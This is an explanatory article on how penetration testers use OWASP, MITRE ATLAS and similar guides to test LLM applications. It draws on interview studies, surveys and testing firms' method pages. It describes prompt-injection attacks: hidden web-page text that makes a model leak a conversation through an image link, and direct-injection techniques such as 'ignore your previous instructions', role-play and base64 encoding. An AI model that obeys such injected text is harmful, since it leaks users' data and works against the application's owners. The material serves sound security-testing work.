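# How penetration testers use published guides when they test LLM applications

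## What are the published guides, and in what ways can a tester use one?

Penetration testers attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. Companies hire specialist firms to do this or keep testers on staff. Testers now also test applications that depend on a large language model (LLM), a program that reads and produces text. Examples include customer-service chatbots, assistants that search a company's documents, and agents that send email or change records for a user. These applications have the ordinary weaknesses of web software and some of their own. The best known of the latter is prompt injection, in which text makes an LLM follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the application or its user.

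Several organisations publish guides, meaning documents that tell testers what to test in an LLM application or how to test it. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation that provides its security guidance for free, publishes several. Governments also publish guides. For example, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, covers benchmarks and simulated attacks. Testing firms name guides when they describe their work, but the name alone doesn't show how the tester used the guide.

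### The stages of an engagement

An engagement is one agreed piece of testing work, with a scope, a time limit and a final report. Firms divide it differently, but the usual order is scoping, exploration, testing, rating and reporting, often followed by a retest.

During scoping, the client and tester agree which application the tester may attack, with which accounts and for how many days. They also agree whether the tester will see only the chat window or also the source code, the developers' instructions to the model and the build pipeline. They can choose tests from a guide, or the client can make following one a condition in its request for offers. The agreed access limits how much of any guide the tester can carry out. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a page from a company that sells automated attack testing, recommends sorting OWASP's risk categories by the access they require. A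 tester can probe some of them by chatting with the application, but needs to see the build pipeline and data sources to look for weaknesses in the supply chain or training data.

Next, the tester uses the application as a customer would, and notes every route by which outside text reaches the model and every action the model can trigger. SecureLayer7's *Prompt Injection*, a testing firm's account of its own method, puts this step before the first attack. The less obvious routes it lists include email subject lines that the application forwards to a sorting agent, and text that software reads out of images. A guide can suggest places to look, but the tester has to examine the application to find the routes and actions it actually has.

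Then the tester attacks the application with payloads (texts or files crafted to trigger a weakness) and tries further attacks based on its first responses. A guide may supply a payload, a complete test, or just a reminder that a kind of weakness exists.

Testers need to rate the severity of each weakness they confirm. Guides help less with this than their rankings might suggest. The 2025 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications (OWASP, 2024) ranks prompt injection first among ten risks, but notes that the harm from a successful injection depends largely on the business setting and on how much the model can do. The same injection may be trivial in a chatbot that gives opening hours and serious in an agent with access to payments.

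In the report, the tester writes up each confirmed weakness as a finding, with evidence, a severity rating and advice on fixing it. The tester can cite a guide in the paragraph on method, label a finding with the guide's identifier (the code it gives an entry, such as LLM01:2025), and draw on its list of remedies for the advice. Some reports also have a coverage table, which shows whether and how the tester tested each entry in a guide. After the client has made repairs, a tester repeats the successful attacks in a retest. Written steps are useful for this because a different tester may have to reproduce the attack months later.

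### Four kinds of guide

A risk list names and ranks kinds of weakness without giving test steps. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is the standard example. Its 2025 entry on prompt injection, LLM01:2025, defines the term and separates direct injection, through the user's own input, from indirect injection, through material such as web pages and files that the application reads. It then lists seven protective measures, followed by example attacks. The last measure is to carry out regular penetration tests and attack simulations, treating the model as an untrusted user, but the entry gives no instructions for doing so.

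The example attacks come closest to instructions. In one, a user asks an LLM to summarise a web page that contains hidden text. The text makes the model add an image to its answer that links to an outside address, which leaks the private conversation. A competent tester can turn this into a test by setting up a page with a hidden instruction, asking the application to summarise it, and watching the server at the outside address for a request that contains words from the conversation. But the tester has to decide how to word the instruction, how many attempts to make and when to give up.

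The ranking in OWASP's LLM Top 10 reflects a judgement about LLM applications in general, so it is not a reason to test one weakness before another in a particular engagement. OWASP (2026) issued the current edition in August 2026. It changed the positions and numbers of most entries but still contains explanations, attack scenarios, mitigations and references to other frameworks. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by a security vendor, a vote among practitioners made up three quarters of the score behind each position, and a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents made up the rest. Prompt injection kept first place, although the incident counts alone would have put it outside the top ten.

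"We followed the OWASP Top 10" does not describe a procedure, because two testers could both write it truthfully after sending entirely different attacks. Jannawar starts from the same gap in *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, a University of Washington thesis, noting that the list classifies threats but that no unified automated pipeline exists to turn it into repeatable test cases.

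Test-case guides consist of numbered tests with steps and expected results. The main one for this field is the OWASP AI Testing Guide, version 1.0, from November 2025. SecureLayer7's *AI Pentesting* contrasts it with "another list of AI vulnerabilities". OWASP's public repository for the guide contains 32 tests: 14 for the application, 7 for the model, 6 for the infrastructure and 5 for the data. mastepanoski's *owasp-ai-testing*, a set of instructions for AI agents to run these tests, wrongly gives the total as 44, though the ranges of identifiers on the same page add up to 32.

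The first test, AITG-APP-01, covers direct prompt injection. In mastepanoski's paraphrase its objective is to find out whether a user's input can make the model carry out unintended instructions or get round its safety limits. The tester tries:

- explicit commands to ignore earlier instructions,
- role-play,
- encoded text, for instance in base64,
- characters that break up the structure of the prompt,
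- manipulation spread over several turns of conversation.

The signs that the attack worked come next, such as the model obeying the injected text instead of its own instructions, and then the remedies. A tester can work through these parts in order, and a reviewer can check afterwards whether the tester did.

Even a tester who means to follow the whole guide will usually run only some of its 32 tests. The guide covers trustworthiness in a broad sense, so it includes tests for biased content, invented facts and the quality of explanations, which a client who ordered a security test may not want. Other tests need access that testers often lack. For example, AITG-MOD-03, on poisoned training sets, involves auditing the sources of training data, which a client who rents a model from another company does not have. OWASP classes the guide as an incubator project, its label for work at an early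 stage.

A process guide, such as OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), explains how to organise the work. Red teaming means simulating an attacker, and for AI systems the term also covers testing for harmful or false output. The guide's quick-start section covers setting objectives and scope, assembling a team, modelling likely attacks, testing, choosing tools, reporting, debriefing and retesting after repairs. Later chapters divide testing into four phases, for the model, the implementation, the whole system and its behaviour in use, with checklists for each. OWASP calls the guide a "high-level, introductory primer" and leaves practical procedures to later papers.

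A team can follow such a guide in order, but the guide only outlines a project. Step three is to consider how attackers might exploit the chosen applications, and two teams will do that differently. When OWASP announced the guide, it also encouraged readers to adapt the checklists to their own circumstances. A team can therefore depart from the text and still use the guide as intended, so "we followed the guide" is a weak claim here too, though for a different reason than with the Top 10.

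The fourth kind, the technique catalogue, is a numbered collection of attackers' methods. The best-known one for AI is MITRE ATLAS, published by MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. It groups techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's immediate aim, such as gaining first access or getting data out. The entry AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection, describes how an attacker feeds a model text that makes it act in unintended ways, and separates direct from indirect injection, much as OWASP does. Unlike a risk list, which classifies an application's flaws, a catalogue classifies attackers' actions, so a tester can combine its entries to describe an attack that moves from a poisoned document to a stolen file. It does not explain how to try a technique on a particular application or what result would count as a failure.

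According to Respan, the Top 10 supplies the scope, and the AI Testing Guide and the Red Teaming Guide supply the procedure. This is broadly right, though only the AI Testing Guide gives procedures for individual tests.

### Three uses and their traces

Procedural use means carrying out a guide's tests in order, as written. In the strict sense it requires a test-case guide.

A tester can use any guide with a list of entries to check coverage, which means testing by their own method and using the guide to check that they left out no kind of weakness. They can do this early, while planning the work, or late, while there is still time to fill a gap. Respan recommends doing it early by going through the ten risks, naming the feature of the application that makes each one reachable, and labeling any that nobody tested as untested. A tick against a category does not show how hard the tester tried.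 NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026) raises this doubt about passing test suites for AI in general.

In reporting use, a tester cites a guide or its identifiers mainly so that clients, auditors or buyers recognise the work. The guide does not influence which attacks the tester tries. This is not necessarily dishonest, since a shared name for a weakness helps a client compare reports from two firms or pass a finding to the right team.

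Each use would leave different marks in the papers of an engagement.

| Use | Work plan | Test log | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Lists the guide's tests by identifier, in the guide's order | One record per test, with the prescribed steps, the result and any departure from the text | Results for every test, including those that found nothing |
| Coverage | Follows the application's features, with a note of which guide entries each feature touches | The tester's own order, with some late tests that fill gaps in the list | A coverage table, with some entries marked as untested or not applicable |
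| Reporting | No guide, or only its name in the offer | No identifiers | Identifiers on the findings and a guide in the paragraph on method; nothing on entries without a finding |

The plan and the log are more reliable than the report for telling the uses apart, because they show when the tester used the guide. A firm can fill in the report's coverage table from memory on the last afternoon, and it may look the same as one that guided the work from the start. If the log shows that the tester added a test on day four and noted that no earlier test had covered resource consumption, that is good evidence of coverage use. An identifier that first appears in the draft report points to reporting use.

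A tester can use the guides in all three ways during one engagement. Suppose a tester has five days to test a support chatbot that searches a company's manuals and can open repair tickets. The tester runs AITG-APP-01 and AITG-APP-02, the tests for direct and indirect injection, as written. No written test fits the ticket function well, so the tester spends two days on attacks of their own design. On day four, the tester looks through the Top 10, notices the risk of runaway computing costs, and adds an hour of long requests that need a lot of computing. In the report, the tester gives every finding an OWASP and an ATLAS identifier because the client's security department files its problems that way. The firm would say that it "used the OWASP guides", but that description wouldn't distinguish between running written tests, checking for missed risks, and labelling findings.

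### What kinds of evidence could show which use occurred

Watching testers at work would give the best evidence of how they use the guides. An observer could see which documents a tester opened, when they opened them, and what they typed next. Such studies are hard to arrange because a client would have to let an outsider watch an attack on its systems.

Interviews are the second-best source of evidence about how testers use guides. Testers can explain why they dropped a guide halfway or never opened it, which logs don't show. But they speak from memory and may describe a tidier method than the one they practised. Surveys reach more people but give less detail, since a tester who ticks "we use OWASP" could be using it in any of the three ways.

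Delivered reports come third. They come from real engagements, and a firm has to answer to its client for what they contain. But most stay confidential, so the public ones are a selected minority, and even a candid report omits most of the log. Their rank depends on the question. For example, a delivered report is better than any interview for learning how findings get their identifiers, because it shows the identifiers.

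Firms' descriptions of their own methods are weaker evidence, because they set out what a firm intends to do or wants buyers to believe it does. For example, SecureLayer7 writes that published research, including LLM01:2025 and MITRE ATLAS, informs its choice of payloads. A firm could truthfully write this if it turned OWASP's example attacks into tests, if it checked its own library against a published catalogue for gaps, or if its staff had only read both guides.

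Marketing is the weakest evidence of use, since a sales page may name a guide only because buyers search for it. General statements about the profession also call for caution when they cite no tester or firm. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a reference entry on a programming education site, says security teams use the list "as a coverage checklist", which is plausible, but it names no team. Popularity figures don't show whether testers use a guide either. OWASP (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads of the new Top 10 in its first 48 hours, but some of those copies may have been only cited or never read.

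## What have testers said in interviews and surveys?

No known interview study has asked people who test the security of LLM applications for clients how they use guides. Researchers have interviewed conventional penetration testers, people who red team generative AI for harmful output, and people who build collections of attack prompts. The conventional testers do the same job on different systems. The other two groups work on LLMs, but few of them test security for clients.

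### Conventional testers build their own checklists

*Understanding Hackers' Work* (Happe and Cito, 2023) gives the closest account of everyday practice. Happe and Cito interviewed twelve testers from roughly Central Europe, each with at least four years in IT security. In web tests, all interviewees combined intuitive exploration of the application with exhaustive testing against a checklist or standard, and neither regularly came first. Testers who had automated the checklist often ran it while they explored by hand.

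Most of what the testers called intuition was experience. One looked for the programming errors they used to make themselves, and another took an interest in any function that let users upload files. Testers don't need a guide for this, but a checklist helps when their experience or attention runs out. At least one tester found web applications monotonous and lost motivation after three or four days, and testers worried about missing a weakness that someone would later exploit. They regarded using a checklist for coverage as quality control.

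The checklists are rarely OWASP's own, however. Firms commonly start from an OWASP Top 10, an OWASP standard that lists security requirements, and an OWASP testing guide. They extend this material in house and seldom publish the resulting checklist. A tester may therefore work through the firm's checklist without ever opening OWASP's. If the firm says its method derives from OWASP and the tester says they don't use the OWASP guide, both can be telling the truth.

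How closely testers kept to a list also depended on the kind of work. An ordinary penetration test had a narrow target and took one or two people five to ten days. Two interviewees called such tests "catalog-based", which is the closest the study comes to procedural use. Red teams had a mission, such as reaching a particular server, and did not aim for broad coverage. Testers of industrial control systems sometimes held a workshop with the customer to choose the attack scenarios, then ran only those.

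None of the twelve interviewees mentioned the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), a community standard for running a whole test, or MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques and the model for ATLAS. This surprised Happe and Cito. But failing to mention a guide in an open-ended interview is weak evidence that a tester doesn't use it, particularly if it is a catalogue they might open only to label findings. Happe and Cito also cite earlier work by van den Hout, who found that only one penetration-testing methodology was widely used and that testers did not follow its advice on a structured approach.

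In a 2016 British study, *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, Knowles, Baron and McGarr drew on interviews with 54 people: testers and others at testing firms, clients, and staff of the bodies that set requirements for both. They concluded that the industry might need standards for what happens before and after the practical testing, where clients received ambiguous and inconsistent services, but not for the testing methods themselves. The British Standards Institution was a partner in the research, and one of the authors came from there. A standards body has little reason to play down the need for standards, so the conclusion about methods carries some weight.

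The interviewees also strongly opposed any new standard for the skills of individual testers, partly because techniques changed too quickly for a standards document to keep up. Some providers had doubts even about the existing test specification for Cyber Essentials, an entry-level British security certificate. They questioned whether different firms could apply it consistently when its guidelines were ambiguous and required subjective judgement. But Knowles and colleagues wanted to learn whether the industry needed more standards, and someone who sees no need for a standard method may already have a good one or may simply not want to follow anyone else's.

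Some of this probably carries over to LLM applications. They have web interfaces, user accounts and databases, so a firm's web checklist still applies to much of the work. OWASP's LLM Top 10 and AI Testing Guide are also LLM counterparts to two of the three documents from which firms built their web checklists. A firm that already turns OWASP documents into in-house lists would probably do the same with these.

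Testers build in-house checklists over many engagements, but the AI Testing Guide is only about a year old. The testers in Happe and Cito's study thought checklists worked better for web and mobile applications, which resemble one another, than for connected devices, which vary too much for a single list. LLM applications could fit either description. Chatbots that answer questions from a company's manuals are much alike, but an agent that issues refunds has little in common with one that edits source code.

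Testers also learn less from a checklist item when they test an LLM. The same attack can succeed once and fail on the next attempt, so a tester learns little by trying it once and ticking the box. Conventional tests can be ambiguous too, for example when a delayed response might or might not reveal a flaw in a database query. Testers probably still explore first-hand and check against a list when they work on LLMs, but it is less certain that the list helps them catch as much.

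### List-following among people who red team generative AI

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) was the earliest substantial interview study of LLM red teaming and is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers built their categories from the interviews instead of testing a hypothesis, an approach called grounded theory. They described red teaming as a manual, non-malicious search for a model's limits, driven largely by curiosity, and sorted the attacks into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. OWASP published its first LLM Top 10 in the same year, so the people interviewed had to work out their own methods.

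By the time Ren, Cheon and Li published *Organization Matters* (2025), red teaming had become a job with managers and work quotas. They interviewed 17 people in China. Eight were in-house red teamers or engineers who doubled as red teamers, five were university researchers, two worked for firms that test other companies' systems, one was a product manager and one was an outside expert. More than half had less than a year's experience. The study recruited people whose work dealt with harm to users and turned away two who worked on AI in textile manufacturing because their work did not. Most of the interviews therefore concern harmful content, and only the two people from testing firms had a role close to that of a penetration tester on an engagement.

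Several interviewees worked from lists that someone else had written. One worked for a large social media platform whose AI system commented on users' posts. The four team members each monitored a different set of assigned keywords, and they discussed only those keywords when they met. Another interviewee, the outside expert, helped test a chatbot developed by the government. He received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and by firms that monitor online content and public opinion. His task was to write prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce any of the terms.

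An engineer at an e-commerce company gave a commercial reason for such limits. Violations were common in the industry and regulators were unlikely to single her company out, she said, so it aimed to be the "second least" compliant. She added that being the safest would lose it customers' goodwill. Ren and colleagues see a wider pattern of companies testing only for what the regulator penalises. The engineer's account is more about her company's attitude to compliance than about how anyone ran a test, but it suggests why a team might have no reason to look beyond its list.

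Following a keyword list differs from procedural use because the list gives the forbidden outputs but testers must invent the prompts, just as they must invent the attacks when they use a risk list. It also differs somewhat from coverage use. The list defined the scope of the social media team's work, so the team had no occasion to notice anything missing from it.

How far this applies to OWASP's guides depends on who, if anyone, requires testers to follow them. The Chinese keyword lists came from managers and the state, whereas OWASP cannot compel anyone to test anything. But a contract that limits an engagement to an OWASP list could have a similar effect.

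The same study also contains evidence against following a list. The outside expert recalled a manager who told the red team to use their imagination and avoid attacks already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed those. Ren and colleagues add that defenders often see a list of known attacks before the test and strengthen the system against those attacks, so red teamers who use the list find less and come under pressure to produce something new.

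This part of the argument relies heavily on one manager's remark, and the manager's reasoning is doubtful. A published attack is harmless only if someone has fixed the weakness, and a tester finds that out by trying the attack. The paper notes that the forbidden strategies might still have been relevant. The anecdote does show that an organisation can discourage testers from using published material, which is easy to overlook because vendors cite guides so freely.

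The expert with the list of several thousand terms is also the one whose manager wanted novelty. The two accounts are compatible, because he used the list to identify which outputs would count as a failure, and the manager told him which attacks not to bother with. Testers of LLM applications could split their work in the same way, using a guide to determine which kinds of weakness they must cover and choosing the attacks themselves. If they do, "Do you follow a guide?" is a poor interview question, since the answer is yes for the weaknesses they cover and no for the attacks they choose.

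Many test ideas came from people rather than documents. One contractor planned tests in discussion with clients. The other contractor's company recruited particularly aggressive users and placed them among its professional red teamers. One internal red teamer began the day by reading about new AI technologies and threats, then designed test plans with colleagues. The paper also cites informal cues from developers as a source of ideas in industry, although its example is an interviewee who was a university researcher. He warned that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines and become less creative.

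None of the interviewees quoted in the study mentions an OWASP guide or MITRE ATLAS. The study's sample questions cover strategies, automated tools and databases of prompts, but not published guides, so the interviewees had little prompting to mention one.

The two contractors said more about pressure from their superiors. One described the work as simulating hostile hackers to find faults in networks and systems, including security bugs in the interface. On the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. The other helped test weather-prediction software. The team reached the backend and paused the sensors connected to the AI system, and leaders eventually ordered the attacks to stop. A tester ordered to stop could not finish a numbered set of tests, even if they wanted to.

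LLM testing also differs from conventional work in how much testers automate. Web testers can leave much of a checklist to scanners, so they can cover it thoroughly in little time. Of the 15 red teamers Ren and colleagues counted on this point, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the available ones, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Running every item in a long guide by hand takes up most of a short engagement. AI agents have improved a great deal since those interviews, and testers could follow a guide step by step in less time by using them, as in mastepanoski's instructions for running the OWASP tests with agents.

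Ren and colleagues warn that a taxonomy of harms or attacks can become a "rigid script". But they also recommend taxonomies to teams that have stopped finding anything, as a way to check their coverage by comparing strategies and noticing blind spots.

### What happens when people borrow categories

A tester who checks coverage against the OWASP Top 10 accepts OWASP's division of the subject into ten parts. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of what people do with borrowed categories. It is based on interviews with 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations meant to provoke unsafe answers. Twelve had created their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry. The researchers excluded projects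 centred on security exploits when recruiting. The participants had no client, no agreed scope and no report to deliver, so the study provides useful evidence about categories but little about engagements.

Those who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of harm. Two drew harmful instructions from AdvBench, a widely used set of 500 adversarial strings. Another used BeaverTails, which divides malicious questions into 14 categories of harm. Others filtered prompts with automatic safety classifiers, and so adopted the classifier makers' definition of unsafe. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that their interviewees rarely challenged the definitions they had adopted.

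Some chose a dataset for reasons that had little to do with its quality. One picked a dataset because earlier papers had used it, so the results could be compared fairly. Testing firms have the same reason to use OWASP's categories. The motive is reasonable, but it favours whichever dataset or list is already popular, even if another would fit the application better.

A few interviewees adapted what they borrowed. One removed 100 copyright prompts from the HarmBench dataset because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them. Another focused on illegal activity and gave less attention to fake news about celebrities, which he considered less severe. A tester with five days makes the same kind of choice when deciding how much time to give each of the ten OWASP risks.

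People who built datasets from scratch had more freedom, and some began with the application. One first asked what the system was for, such as serving an insurance company or answering customers' questions, and then decided which data he needed. For a dataset about stigmas, his team consulted people and papers, then kept the stigmas that seemed reasonable to them and to people living in the United States.

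Two interviewees who collected real conversations between people and models chose their categories differently. One fixed 22 categories before the work began, while the other collected the conversations first and then sorted them into six types of risk. Fixing categories beforehand makes the work systematic, but it can lead researchers to miss harms that nobody expected. Drawing categories from the conversations can help them catch those harms, though it depends more on their own judgement. Web testers who both explore and run a checklist get some of the benefits of each approach.

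The interviewees judged coverage very differently. One considered a dataset representative because it had examples in every category of a published taxonomy of language-model risks. Coverage tables rely on the same reasoning, which works only if the taxonomy is complete, and the interviewees seldom questioned that. Another looked at the examples within categories and was less impressed, saying that BeaverTails listed more than 100 harmful actions but that most of the sentences reworded the same action. A third said no dataset could be representative, because new exploits and risks keep appearing.

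Four of the interviewees wanted diversity as well as coverage, because prompts that differ by only a few words don't test anything new. In security testing, for example, a tester can send forty versions of "ignore your previous instructions" under LLM01:2025 and tick off the entry with plenty of evidence, but never test indirect injection by placing an instruction in a document that the application reads.

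Nineteen of the 22 researchers studied attacks that consist of one message. Only three studied attacks spread over a conversation, although one of them had found that a model may refuse a direct request and then comply after several turns. The AI Testing Guide's first test includes manipulation over several turns, so a tester who ran it as written would try something that most of these researchers did not, which is a small point in favour of procedural use.

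### The Cobalt surveys

The largest surveys that touch on LLM testing come from Cobalt, which sells penetration testing through an online platform. Its *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) draws on a survey of 450 security practitioners, managers and executives early that year. "Practitioner" here can mean anyone who works in security, and the report does not give the number of respondents who test applications themselves.

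The published results cover the growth of generative AI, whether security teams can keep up, what worries them, what they want from suppliers, and whether they regularly test their AI products, which two thirds did. (A heading in the report gives one third, apparently a mix-up between those who test and those who don't.) Asked which AI risks most concerned their company, 46% chose the disclosure of sensitive information and 30% chose prompt injection, the risk that OWASP ranks first. These figures measure concern at the companies that own the applications and don't show which guides testers consulted.

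No published result from the 2025 survey covers the use of guides. The report mentions the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications only where Cobalt recommends it as a "minimum baseline" and where the company describes its own methods. The recommendation appears a few pages from the survey percentages, so readers could easily mistake it for a survey finding.

Cobalt published two accounts of survey results in 2026. *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* covers 450 security professionals, and *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* gives the number as 455. In both, 57% of leaders but only 15% of practitioners believe their organisation consistently meets its repair deadlines. The two documents therefore almost certainly describe the same survey, which should be counted only once.

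The 2026 results cover confidence, budgets, repair deadlines, security incidents involving LLMs, weaknesses that automated testing missed, and support for a pause to strengthen defences. According to the Pulse Report's summary, 60% of security teams say they need better LLM testing capability. Neither document has results on how anyone uses a guide. The Pulse Report recommends industry-standard AI security frameworks as a baseline instead of an adapted web checklist, but this is again Cobalt's advice rather than a survey finding.

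The disagreement over deadlines is indirectly relevant to guides. Leaders were almost four times as likely as practitioners to believe that their organisation met its deadlines, even though that is fairly easy to check. It is much harder for a manager to know how a tester used a guide, so a survey of managers would probably measure how firms are supposed to use guides.

Cobalt's *PTaaS Ranked 4x More Effective Than Bug Bounties for Uncovering Complex Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an anonymous survey of 198 professionals in the company's own pool of testers. They compared penetration testing as a service, which Cobalt sells, with bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for each weakness they report. Ninety-eight per cent preferred the service. These testers get work through Cobalt, so they are not neutral on that question, though they would have been well placed to answer questions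 about guides. Cobalt's *Pentester Profile Report* (2026), the page that offers the full results, advertises findings on bug bounties, testers' programming experience, unapproved AI tools and the need for human testers, but not on guides.

Cobalt has publicised two more surveys, both of people who buy or manage testing. *Pentesting Pulse Report Reveals Widening Satisfaction Gap* covers 150 senior security leaders, and *Majority of Security Leaders Say Traditional Pentesting Can't Keep Pace* (2026) covers 400 professionals in North America responsible for offensive security strategy. There is no known survey in which testers report how they used a guide when testing an LLM application.

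### A question that would settle the matter

A survey could fill the gap with one well-built question, put to people who have personally tested an LLM application for a client or employer in the past year:

*Think of the last such engagement you finished. For each published guide that your offer, work plan or report named, which of these did you do? Choose all that apply.*

- *I ran tests from the guide as written. (How many, and out of how many?)*
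- *I worked from a checklist or tool that my firm had derived from the guide.*
- *I compared my own tests with the guide before testing ended.*
- *I added at least one test because that comparison revealed a gap.*
- *I used the guide to label findings or write the report after testing ended.*
- *The client or an auditor required us to name the guide.*
- *I did not open the guide during the engagement.*

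The question is about the last engagement because people asked what they "usually" do tend to describe their best habits. Respondents can choose several answers because they may use a guide in more than one way during an engagement. The option about derived checklists is based on the experience of conventional testers, many of whom would otherwise have to choose between two misleading answers. The fourth option distinguishes comparisons that changed the work from those that only confirmed it.

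Respondents who chose only the labelling option would be clear cases of reporting use, whether or not a client required the labels. Running 30 of the AI Testing Guide's 32 tests as written would be a clear case of procedural use, but running two would not. To check the answers, the researchers should ask a random subset of respondents for their test logs, with client details removed. If half of those who reported adding a test could not point to it in the log, the survey's figure for coverage use would be far too high.

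## What do testing firms say they do with the guides?

Testing firms name guides far more readily than the interviewed testers did, mostly in documents meant to win customers. Edgescan's *AI/LLM Penetration Testing (LLMPT)* (February 2026) and NCC Group's *AI Security Testing Services* are data sheets, as is Synack (2023), which is more exact. KoreLogic's *AI Security Testing*, TrustedSec's *Large Language Model (LLM) Assessment* and Security Innovation's *GenAI LLM Testing* are service pages with a few sentences about method.

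Other firms give more detail. *How We Test AI* (Damiris, 2026) describes the method of the testing firm Anvil Secure. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) and cirosec's *Penetration Testing LLM-Based Web Applications* (2026) describe weaknesses that the firms' testers found for clients. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI models, gives advice on planning a red-team exercise. HackerOne's *H1 LLM Application Pentest* and Cobalt's *AI/LLM Methodologies* are product documentation that describes what a test will include. Such documentation deserves more trust than a slogan because customers can complain if the firm leaves out part of a documented test.

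All twelve firms name the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. KoreLogic and TrustedSec also name the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or its publications. KoreLogic adds the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML).

| Statement | Guides named | Wording | Test steps from a guide? | The firm's own part | Use it points to |
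|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damiris, for Anvil Secure | Top 10; OWASP's LLM Security Verification Standard | "combined with" | No, the test cases come from a study of the application | Research tools | Not procedural; otherwise unclear |
| Kroll | Top 10 | "aligns with", "baseline", "goes beyond" | None mentioned | LLMs that attack other LLMs | Coverage |
| KoreLogic | Top 10, ATLAS, CSA, NIST, BIML | "guided by", "tested against" | CSA guidance for agents, no steps given | Reviews of architecture and vendors' products | Coverage |
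| Edgescan | Top 10, ATLAS | "based on", "drawing on" | Attack techniques, but no steps | Its own test plan | Coverage or reporting |
| TrustedSec | Top 10, NIST AI 600-1 | "informed by" | None mentioned | Manual testing, advice on root causes | Unclear |
| HiddenLayer | Top 10, GenAI Red Teaming Guide | "informs what to test" | Project phases only | A playbook of techniques | Coverage, during planning |
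| Synack | Top 10 | "tests eight of" | None mentioned | A pool of outside researchers | Partial coverage |
| NCC Group | Top 10, ATLAS, an OWASP list for machine learning | "in line with" | None mentioned | A method that treats models as attackers | Coverage, beside its own method |
| cirosec | Top 10 | "see" | None mentioned | Source-code review | None stated |
| Security Innovation | Top 10 | "follows", "includes" | No, its own test cases | More than 25 test cases | Coverage, within a fixed procedure |
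| HackerOne | Top 10 | Objectives named after entries | No, its own test cases | 89 test cases | Coverage and reporting |
| Cobalt | Top 10 | "based on" | An aim for each entry, no steps | Techniques that vary between tests | Coverage |

### What the wording commits a firm to

A firm's choice of verb reveals little about how it uses a guide. Cobalt's documentation describes a method "based on" the Top 10, while its sales page, *AI and LLM Pentest*, describes one "informed by" it.

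No firm in the table claims to use a guide as a procedure. Security Innovation comes closest, with a fixed procedure that it wrote itself. It says, "Each engineer follows the same test methodology", which combines the Top 10 with the firm's own test cases. The documented cases give the input, the expected output and an analysis of the result.

The OWASP AI Testing Guide does have steps, but none of the twelve statements mentions it. Security Innovation's page and Synack's data sheets predate the guide's first version, but several of the other statements date from 2026. *LLM Pentesting*, by another testing firm, BreachLock, mentions the guide's repeatable test cases as a resource for testers rather than as BreachLock's own procedure.

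HackerOne has built a detailed testing procedure from OWASP's 2025 risk list. It uses the list's ten entries as objectives and adds two more, for AI agents and AI safety. It divides these twelve objectives into 89 test cases. For example, improper output handling is split into twelve types of injection. Each test case has 8 to 15 points to validate, so a tester who followed all 89 literally would have to validate roughly 700 to 1,300 points.

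Under HackerOne's *H1P Methodology V3.9*, which covers all its kinds of test, testers "follow asset-specific checklists", but the test cases are "non-restrictive" and leave them free to explore. Many of the web test cases, such as the one for session puzzling, have the same names as tests in OWASP's Web Security Testing Guide, so HackerOne has probably worked that guide into its own lists, much as the testers in Happe and Cito's study described doing. A firm could do the same with the AI Testing Guide and never name it to customers.

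Cobalt's public documentation is less detailed. It states an objective and a focus for each entry from LLM01 to LLM10. Under excessive agency, for example, testers identify every action the model can take on its own, such as sending an email, and try to trick it into taking unauthorised ones. The list determines what testers must attempt, but they choose their own techniques and scripts, so by Cobalt's account they use it for coverage.

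HiddenLayer uses the guides during planning. The Top 10 helps a team choose its objectives, and OWASP's GenAI Red Teaming Guide organises the phases of work. A playbook then matches each objective with techniques. For example, if the team wants to know whether a model will produce toxic content, the playbook might suggest prompt injection and include sample prompts for less experienced colleagues. 7ASecurity's *LLM Pentesting Checklist* (2026) recommends a similar order: "Scope first, checklist second". The firm warns that testers who skip scoping produce findings that the client can't act on.

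Some firms' wording could describe more than one use of the guides. Edgescan values OWASP and ATLAS for "identifying and categorizing" threats, but testers have to identify threats during testing and can categorise them afterwards. TrustedSec's "informed by" and SecureLayer7's similar claim about its payloads are equally vague. Redfox Security is unusually open about reporting in *LLM API Pentesting*. It organises its method around the 2025 edition, which it describes as the version most auditors now expect.

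### Firms that test only part of the list

Synack said in data sheets from 2023 and 2024 that it tested eight of the ten entries, which it named. An internal team would check a report on each of the eight, including details of the researcher's method, before customers received it. The two missing entries were model denial of service, in which an attacker overloads a model or runs up its costs, and overreliance, in which people trust its wrong answers. *AI Security Assessment*, another vendor's page, lists all ten entries of that edition.

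Neither data sheet gives a reason for leaving these out. The closest thing to one is a remark in an undated Synack blog post that researchers check for "testable flaws". Overloading a live service can disrupt the client's business, and overreliance depends on the users as well as the software, so a tester might reasonably avoid both. But Synack included training data poisoning and supply chain weaknesses, which are hardly easier to test from outside. It may also have moved part of its testing for overreliance into another product, since the 2024 data sheet offers a separate audit in which researchers try to get the AI to state falsehoods.

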